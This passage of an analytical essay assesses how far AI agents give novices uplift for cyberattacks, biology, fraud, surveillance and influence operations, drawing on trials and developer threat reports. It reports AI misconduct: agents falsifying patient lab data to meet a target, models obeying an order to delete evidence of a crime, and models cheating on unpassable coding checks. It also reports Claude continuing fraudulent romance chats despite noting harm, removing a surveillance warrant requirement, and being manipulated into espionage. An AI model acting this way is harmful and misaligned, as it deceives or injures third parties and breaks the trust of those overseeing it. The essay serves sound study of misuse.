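An earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had a more striking result. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favorable to it would occur about 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, although its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck,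 which probably raised the success rate in both groups. The pilot is consistent with substantial uplift, but it is far too small to outweigh the larger trial.

Novices gained more clearly on biology tasks that they could do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of such tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The results are measured differently from those in the laboratory, as shares of the available marks rather than shares of people who finished:

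| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three central laboratory tasks, all completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 |
| Los Alamos bacteria task, first attempt | 20% (1 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) | +40 |
| Computer-based biology tasks overall | about 5% | over 17% | about +12 |
| Computer-based virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 |

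Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites this figure as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. But the figure's confidence interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success instead of the success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is closer to three and a half times. The difference is about 12 percentage points, roughly the same as for growing cells. The 4.16 figure therefore exaggerates the contrast between digital and physical work, though the contrast may well be real.

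The written tests also relied on only ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it. Their scores on the virology test beat the experts' 22.2 percent, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On one long virology task, the group with AI did no better, scoring 53 percent against 58 percent for the group without it. Zhang and colleagues think AI gave no advantage there because both groups had received the key scientific paper, and much of AI's value would have been in finding it. A faulty prompt and some refusals complicate that result, but it fits the general point that AI adds less for people who already have a good source.

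### Is the novice the bottleneck?

The best AI model working alone did better than novices using AI on most of the tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models alone scored 49 percent and the assisted novices 25 percent. Most participants tried to check the AI's answers, but those who deferred to it more tended to do better, presumably because they knew too little to tell a good answer from a bad one.

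Novices clearly beat the models on only one set of questions, from a general test called Humanity's Last Exam. This result is weak evidence that people add something to the models' performance, because some participants had found questions from that test online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

If a novice using a chatbot does worse than the model does alone, the novice is probably the bottleneck, and an agent can remove it by carrying out the steps itself. In a laboratory, someone still has to handle the cells, so an agent can't take over every step. Agents should therefore add a lot to what unskilled people can do on computers and much less to what they can do with biological materials.

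For computer tasks, the evidence largely supports the argument. At the university contest, agents avoided the prompting mistakes that held people back. In the RAND retest, an agent given simple instructions finished attacks that almost no participant with a chatbot had finished. The user still has to choose the goal and judge the result, which are the skills novices lack most in ordinary work. But a thief can often judge the result without training, since anyone can recognize a list of patients' names and addresses. The skills an agent is worst at replacing therefore matter less for a crime like this than for building a reliable staffing forecast.

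The evidence for the laboratory half of the argument is weaker than it seems. Both laboratory studies used models that are now well over a year old. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues encouraged participants to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a report, so participants could delegate some of their reading. But deep research is a small part of what current agents can do, and with only five people using AI, the pilot can't show how much it helped.

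Some of the difficulties in the laboratory also came from work done at a computer. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, chatbots gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Participants struggled with a task that depended on analyzing genetic sequences, because the chatbots often made mistakes in the sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Models have since improved a great deal at this kind of reasoning. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Manual skill was evidently not the only obstacle, and for growing cells it was a smaller one than expected.

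Agents may also become able to carry out some physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists operating AI-powered automated laboratories among the concerns about uplift. If a machine handles the samples and accepts instructions from software, an agent could direct work that now requires a trained person. However, a novice might not be able to get access to such a laboratory, and its operators could check what customers ask for.

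But the trials also made laboratory work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, materials and safety training, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. AI advice would not have supplied any of those things. It is reasonable to believe that agents add less to biological harm than to computer crime, but the size of the difference will remain a guess until someone repeats the laboratory trials with current agents.

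### What agents could do by December 2026

RAND's challenges were small compared with a company's whole network. In April 2026, AISI reported testing models on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6, one of the models that had been enough for every RAND challenge, completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

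AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, gives the results for Zero Energy, the hardest one so far. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had no planted way in, and its security was stronger. AISI took five months to design and build it with a security firm, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

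| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Neither successful model had human help. They also made and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests, so they did more than follow known recipes.

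How much a newer model helps also depends on what the older one could already do. On Zero Energy, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with either newer model raised the success rate from zero to 100 percent. On RAND's challenges, the same replacement would probably add almost nothing, because a model from early 2026 already solved them all. A test that every model passes can't be used to measure whether a newer model gives criminals new abilities.

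The conditions of the December test limit what it shows about novices. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would normally face. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results apply most directly to a person who can get around the safeguards and who attacks a network where nobody notices an intruder for most of a day. In the RAND trial, refusals made the chatbots slower to use, but in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Both studies involved older models and safeguards for different subjects, so neither shows how often a novice would get GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a network.

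AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. This second criterion is close to the definition of delegation and includes no requirement about the user's skill.

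Some tasks are still too hard for these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard and none of those rated elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17 percent of the hard ones. A person who wants to break into the best-protected systems may still need expertise that no agent supplies, but few small businesses are that well protected.

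These tests measure what attackers gain, but defenders can use agents too. How much this offsets the attackers' gain depends on how quickly defenders find and fix weaknesses, which none of the studies measured. After the December results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. A hospital with its own security staff can follow that advice much more easily than a dentist's practice.

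## What have people done with agents they turned to harm?

In the summer of 2025, a single criminal used Anthropic's Claude Code to steal data from healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, then threatened to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacks affected at least 17 organizations within about a month, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

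The criminal gave the agent standing instructions and a cover story about authorized security testing. The agent looked for vulnerable organizations, decided how to get in and what to take, estimated from the stolen accounts how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. A gang would normally divide that work among several people. The case is weaker evidence of what novices can do, because the standing instructions included detailed methods of attack, which suggests that the criminal was already skilled. But Anthropic also described people with few technical skills who had developed ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some of it was for sale, so people with even less skill could use it.

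That November, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign by a state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code into attacking targets around the world, and people stepped in at only a few key moments, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Its range of techniques was no wider than that of dozens of less dangerous attackers. Its advantage was the scaffolding its members had built, which let the agent move from one stage of a break-in to the next without waiting for instructions.

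Using a copy of that scaffolding takes much less skill than building it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports the same way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Several of these attackers had downloaded free agent software that does much of what the spies' scaffolding did.

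### Four attackers with different skills

Four of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involve people with very different backgrounds:

| Attackers | What people did | What agents did | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking activist | Chose European parties, media and think tanks; published the stolen records | Looked for ways in, checked each other's findings, helped build a search engine for the records | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
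| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | Built the system, read its results, took part in some break-ins | Searched for unknown flaws day and night, scouted foreign governments | Targeted about 50 organizations |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Set general goals, such as customer data; demanded payment | Made sense of unfamiliar systems, took and sorted the data | Took data on about 200 customers of one software firm |
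| Suspected Russian state service | Chose governments and drone makers; adjusted the agents' instructions | Ran deceptive emails, sorted stolen data, rebuilt tools that defenders had detected | Targeted more than 20 organizations |

Anthropic presents the activist as an example of AI turning low-level "hacktivists" into serious threats. The activist used agents to break into political organizations and their software suppliers, and took donor lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications that included data on minors. One theft covered about 140,000 records, some of which showed people's political opinions. The activist then combined this with older stolen data so that anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. One person did all of this, but Anthropic doesn't say what that person could do before using Claude. The activist also built specialized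 software for finding stolen passwords to AI services, so they may well have been a good programmer already.

The students also had prior experience. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the operation to two undergraduates, but Anthropic identifies them as two members of a larger group. The agents mostly increased how much work they could do. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month, and some of the research continued while the people running it were away.

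The criminals most resemble the stranger who asks an agent to get into the dentist's network. Anthropic found that they often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the agent. In one operation, agents did nearly all the work of gaining access to the accounts of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. But the criminals knew which data would sell and how to frighten a company into paying, a kind of experience that RAND's hacking challenges left out.

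The Russian service already had plenty of skilled people. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group, and reports that it stole mail from drone manufacturers and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Agents save a service like this labor and help it recover faster when defenders detect it.

People still chose the victims, reviewed the results and decided how to profit. Handing more of the work to agents didn't make each break-in worse, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious ones. The main change was that one person could attack more victims. This matters for small organizations because a skilled hacker might not spend a week stealing a dentist's patient records, but could have an agent spend a few hours on it.

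Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is a plausible expert estimate, but nobody can rerun the activist's campaign without AI to check it.

### The 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show what is common. To describe a larger group, Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned for this, chosen because the researchers knew enough about their activity to classify it.

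They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of three things:

risk score = threat posed by the user + Claude's contribution to the harm + actual or potential impact

Security analysts more often multiply such factors, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that a case would still register if one factor was missing. A beginner who accidentally got an agent to produce dangerous software would receive a score despite having no bad intent, and so would a criminal whose software had not yet harmed anyone. The score therefore measures how much a case should worry Anthropic, not whether an attack would succeed.

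The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. More users were asking Claude for help inside networks they had already entered, but most still used it for preparation. Two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to write malicious software, while only 54 of the 832 had used it to move from one part of a victim's network to another.

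Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic got better at recognizing serious misuse, the share of serious cases would increase even if users' behavior hadn't changed. The share of cases above a cutoff can also jump if many scores just below it rise slightly. And a change in the mix of a selected sample can't show that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which is what the researchers conclude.

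Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), so differences in skill account for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The least skilled users used Claude for about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled for about 20.

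The sample does not establish that novices with an agent are nearly as dangerous as experts, because it includes only accounts whose users had done enough to be worth banning and analyzing. Suppose 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts try to misuse an agent, and 20 of the novices and 300 of the experts get far enough to leave a detailed trail. Those 320 accounts could show almost no relationship between skill and risk, even though the experts were 15 times as likely to get that far, because the data would leave out the 980 novices who gave up.

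Skill is also hard to judge from a record of what someone did with an agent. If the agent writes expert-quality software for a beginner, the beginner may look like an expert, and such errors tend to weaken a correlation. The analysis does show that low skill didn't keep people out of the serious cases. RAND's retest with an agent is better evidence of how often a novice would succeed, even though it included no novices.

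Four-fifths of the users had misused Claude Code, but those who used only the chat window had about the same risk scores. This result fits less well with the idea that delegation is what makes AI dangerous. The scores may be similar because they largely reflect what users wanted and whom they might hurt, which doesn't depend on the tool. Chat users who achieved little would also have been less likely to enter the sample.

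### Fraud by people who lacked the time or the skill

Almost anyone can make the friendly conversation that romance fraud requires, but it takes hours with each victim. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep talking and believed that everyone on the apps was human.

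The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make live video calls and follow users on social media. Their job was to reassure anyone who had become suspicious. Claude almost never broke character. In a few exchanges, including some where the user had mentioned a serious illness, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued the conversation.

Anthropic's 2025 report describes North Korean operatives who used false identities to get remote programming jobs at technology companies. Their wages were meant to fund the country's weapons programs. According to Anthropic, such workers used to need extensive training, but these operatives appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without AI. They mostly asked Claude for help with ordinary website work. This is some of the better evidence that unskilled people have used AI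 to do harm, partly because the work was so close to what agents do well for legitimate users. The employers also specified the work and checked the results, which are the parts novices find hardest.

### Surveillance with a smaller staff

Agents have done surveillance work that usually takes programmers, analysts and interpreters. A consultant who probably lives in Bamako used Claude to do most of the engineering on a platform that Mali's state intelligence service can use to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number.

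In another case, someone who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur military units. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator chose whom to approach, looking for people with money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Claude declined some requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

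This case is unusually clear because the operator lacked a language skill and the AI supplied it. But a state can hire an Arabic speaker, so the AI probably only saved it time and money. An AI would give more help to a jealous husband who wants to spy on his wife and has no staff. People like him are missing from Anthropic's surveillance cases, nearly all of which involve state-aligned groups. That may be because such people are rarer, or because a company looking for notable cases would not write about them.

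Claude refused when two linked units that Anthropic associates with Iranian security agencies openly asked it to profile people, but it often helped when they asked for surveillance software. One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year.

### Weapons and biology

The users in Anthropic's weapons and biology cases were mostly specialists. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to work on a guided rocket. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. All five biology cases involved working scientists, whom Anthropic doesn't accuse of intending harm.

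The lack of novices among these cases is consistent with the laboratory trials, in which AI gave beginners little measurable help, but it isn't strong evidence for that finding. Anthropic's biological safeguards aim specifically to stop novices from making known weapons, so a beginner who asked for help would probably have been refused, and the request might never have become a case worth reporting.

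### Influence campaigns still need an audience

The evidence so far suggests that agents have done more damage in other areas than in influence campaigns, even though they can write propaganda in almost unlimited quantities. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising company that had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly any real readers responded. A person in rural Bangladesh, working alone through 29 Claude accounts, produced at least 300 false stories for livestreams, and Anthropic found no sign that they spread beyond the channels that carried them.

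Influence campaigns spread further when they already had a way to reach people. Anthropic rates these operations on a six-category scale of how widely they spread. The highest rating it gave in September, Category Four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that broadcast daily through a local radio station.

OpenAI's experience is similar. In October 2026, its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Yet the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, a use that Huo (2026) also describes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Some of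 the claims about the campaign's success come from those reports, and people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

The Russians did their public work through a sham research center in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees who seem not to have known whom they were working for did much of the center's research themselves. ChatGPT helped with forged "leaked" documents, and officials denied some of the campaign's claims. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Iranians invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published under their names. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

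Neither campaign delegated much to AI. Whatever success the Russians had came from hired researchers and an institution that looked real, and AI mostly helped with the paperwork. Writing was never the hardest part of persuading a foreign public. Agents that get better at building trust with individual people could change this, and the evidence from dating apps suggests they might.

### Stolen access to AI

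Banning an account is less effective if the abuser can switch to someone else's. Companies that build software on a commercial AI model connect to it with an API key, a long password that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic found that criminals now make stealing these keys a goal in itself. A thief can resell a stolen key, use computing power at the victim's expense, and make their own activity look like the victim's.

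The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates took keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If the dentist's practice left a key for its appointment software exposed, a thief could use it to attack others, and investigators would call the dentist first.

A market has developed around access to AI services. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers are stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing. Other users open large numbers of accounts automatically or pool them behind a single connection, which hides who is making each request. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted access to Claude, but connected its customers to a different model and stole their real Anthropic logins.

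One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that in every such case the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own. That is reassuring about Anthropic's security but doesn't help much with misuse, because a thief with a customer's key can also benefit from the trust the customer has earned, including any from an identity check.

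### What Google and the criminals themselves report

Google can see misuse of its own model, Gemini, but its investigators also help organizations after break-ins, so they come across attacks made with other companies' models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at research, deception and writing malicious software. By May, the group had seen a suspected Chinese state-linked actor use agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. It still found that attackers, like everyone else, most often used AI to look things up and solve technical problems.

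The May report also described what Google believes was the first case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The criminals planned to use the attack on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. Google doesn't think they used Gemini. It inferred the role of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, lengthy explanations and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked for help with the rest.

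In a September case, the attacker delegated much more to agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably after money, who broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The agents collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, suggests in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker now uses AI in some capacity. That could be true even if few attackers use agents, since "some capacity" includes asking a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email.

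Google's findings on influence campaigns match those of Anthropic and OpenAI. As of May, Google had seen propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use AI for research, writing and translation, but had seen no breakthrough in what their campaigns could do.

Criminals disagree about how useful AI is. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, reports on the security company Sophos's study of underground forums and messaging channels. Sellers advertised AI kits for deception, malicious software and work inside hacked networks. Some programmers worried that these kits would take their customers, and one complained that quality would fall once developers left the coding to AI. Many members dismissed the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview and thought corporate executives were overreacting.

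Their doubts deserve some weight, since people who commit crimes for a living have good reason to learn what works. But forum posts are a poor measure of how much criminals use agents. Sellers exaggerate, and programmers who fear competition from the tools have a motive to belittle them. Sophos also warns that the loudest enthusiasts and critics dominate the discussion, while others may be testing the tools quietly. Someone who has found a profitable use for an agent gains nothing by announcing it. The posts date from June 2026 or earlier, before several of the more capable models came out.

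### How much misuse goes unrecorded

Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A report of this kind will include the activist who got into 14 organizations but leave out failed break-ins and a great deal of petty fraud. Guru and colleagues don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned in total, so readers can't tell from their figures how common malicious hacking is among Claude's users.

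Anthropic and OpenAI also sell the products they are reporting on. Publishing a case shows that the company is vigilant and that its model is powerful, and both are good for business. The companies can't report attacks they never noticed. Anthropic reports that none of its September hacking cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Those models' safeguards may be the reason, but it is also possible that the people who misused them were better at hiding it.

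Outsiders have confirmed parts of the record. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of a method that the Russian service used against hotel guests, and a tip from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the radio operation. This makes it more likely that the operations happened as described, but only the developer can see from the transcripts how much of the work the agents did. News coverage of the reports, including CyberScoop's, mostly repeats the developers' findings.

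Even the transcripts may cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with older tools and may use several models at different stages. The dating-app studio, for instance, used Claude to hold the conversations, another model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to make the pictures. A developer with access only to the third model's transcripts would see someone editing portraits.

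The largest gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge, leaving the developer no account to ban or transcript to study. Developers know little about this kind of use, and what they do know comes from people who also used their services. Anthropic was able to ban the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform because the consultant wrote the software with Claude. But the finished platform runs on models installed on its own machines, so the ban did not stop it, and Anthropic can't see whose phone numbers the intelligence service looks up.

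## Does delegating to an agent make people readier to do wrong?

The criminal who used Claude Code to extort healthcare providers had presumably decided to commit a crime before giving the agent any work. Delegation might also lead people who would otherwise have behaved decently to do wrong. Suppose a dentist who would never personally forge an insurance claim tells an agent to get as much money as it can from the insurers. If the agent bills for treatment that nobody received, the dentist profits from a fraud without having asked for one. If the dentist does ask for false claims, a receptionist might refuse or tell someone, but an agent might file them.

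In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that cheating makes people uncomfortable because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest and dislike others seeing them that way. Giving an agent a vague goal could ease this discomfort, since the user can profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. The machine doesn't feel the discomfort, so it lacks a reason that leads many human helpers to refuse. The researchers tested both possibilities in 13 experiments.

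### Profiting from a vague goal

Participants in the die-roll task watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Cheating in this task predicts real misconduct, such as dodging fares on public transport.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it for them. Those with a program instructed it in one of three ways:

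| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose examples that were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

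People were more likely to cheat the less explicitly they had to ask for it. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were nearly the same.

The figure for the dial should be read with care, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. Someone who moved it one step away from accuracy counted as a cheat, even though the program would then add only a few cents. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

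To cheat, people who wrote rules had to state outright that a 1 should be reported as a 6, yet they were still less honest than people who reported for themselves, so vague instructions don't explain all the cheating. The researchers had not expected this result, which suggests that having something else make the report encourages some cheating however explicit the instructions are. They had also predicted that more people would delegate when the interface let them cheat without asking for it explicitly, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. People evidently used the vaguer interface to cheat without seeking it out. Their answers to questions about feelings such as guilt showed no clear pattern, so any moral discomfort about cheating is still inferred from what they did.

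Delegating to a machine may not protect a user from blame, for example when a dentist has an agent submit a false claim. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a team caused a bad outcome, observers held a person more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if it was a human. The results in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) are mixed. In one comparison, participants blamed a human user far more than the AI for a hack. In another, they blamed whoever carried out the hack, person or AI, more than whoever gave the instructions.

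### Asking for it in plain language

Real agents take instructions in sentences, so the researchers also had 390 people write instructions in their own words, once for a human helper and once for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as when people wrote rules. The researchers found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

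The 15 percent figure is hard to apply to everyday agents. Participants could write something as vague as "do well for me", and most asked for honest reports, but reporting a die roll leaves much less room for vagueness than running a dental practice. Each participant also wrote instructions for both kinds of helper, and a wish to be consistent may have hidden some of the difference in how they would instruct each one.

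The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. The human helpers complied with 42 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 93 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Giving humans the instructions meant for machines, and machines those meant for humans, made no real difference. In a further test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of such requests and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79 percent.

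The researchers then repeated the comparison with a task in which cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, knowing that a 35 percent "tax" on the declared amount would go to the charity. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked human helpers to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 percent. When told to declare nothing, machines complied 61 percent of the time and humans 26 percent.

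Human and machine helpers were equally likely to declare the full income, doing so in 35 percent of these cases. But 39 percent of the humans declared part of it, while the machines did so only 4 percent of the time. Many people who were told to cheat therefore cheated a little. The Red Cross still received more than it would have under full obedience, but the gap between the machines' 61 percent rate of full obedience and the humans' 26 percent makes the humans look more honest than they were.

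Köbis and colleagues tested whether three kinds of warning would make models refuse dishonest requests: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a reminder that misreporting this particular task is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting it. They placed each warning either in the developer's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly became honest with any of the warnings. The three newer models mostly became honest only when the outright ban came at the end of the request. In the tax task, milder reminders at the end of the request also worked, except on Llama.

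A user who wants to cheat will not add such a ban, though a company could attach one automatically. However, the ban that worked best was specific to the task, so someone would have to think of false dental claims, and every other kind of petty fraud, before users did.

### From a few cents to real agents

Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, at the researchers' expense. Many people who would take the 25 cents would never defraud an insurer, and some who wouldn't lie for 25 cents might do so for $25,000. The experiments are good evidence that the way people give instructions affects their honesty, but they provide little evidence of how much fraud to expect from real agents.

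There seems to be no direct replication with larger stakes or current models. Research on other kinds of behavior is also mixed. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) treat whether delegation makes people more or less honest and cooperative as an open question, and their review includes evidence that people bargain more fairly through an agent they have programmed. Writing rules in advance may lead people to think about what is fair in general rather than what they can get away with in a single case.

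Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the vague-goal problem in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, and have since added models from 2026. They gave agents 40 simulated jobs in which meeting a target honestly was difficult or impossible. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. An agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25, describing the original values as data entry errors.

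Nobody had asked the agent to falsify anything. Across all the jobs, Grok 4.20 deliberately broke the rules in 62.8 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 21.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 in none of its 80. Several models did so almost as often when the instructions only mentioned the target as when they demanded it. Newer models broke the rules more often than their predecessors in four product families and less often in five. Other AI models judged the violations, and Li and colleagues deliberately left loopholes in some of the simulated systems, so these rates don't apply to ordinary office work. They do show that the dentist's vague instruction could lead some agents, but not others, to commit fraud.

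*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested obedience to a much worse request. Each of 16 models monitored staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm. An employee who had found evidence of fraud went to meet the chief executive, then wrote of being trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages. Seven models obeyed in all ten runs, and four never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run.

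Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four models that never obeyed, had complied with 98 percent of requests to cheat at dice. A model's willingness to tell a small lie therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will help conceal a violent crime. The crime results come from a single fictional scenario, which some models may have recognized as a test.

By November 2026, the differences between models had become extreme on at least one kind of task. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave seven models programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, because one of the five automatic checks contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did. The claim that machines lack a human helper's scruples fairly described the four models that Köbis and colleagues used, but it is now too general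 because so much depends on which model the user chooses.

### The accomplice who refuses or talks

The experiments involved one person and one helper, but many serious crimes have needed several people, any of whom could refuse to take part, make excuses or go to the police. If each of ten accomplices has an independent 10 percent chance of talking, the chance that all ten keep quiet is only 35 percent. A person who can replace nine of them with agents faces a much smaller risk of being exposed.

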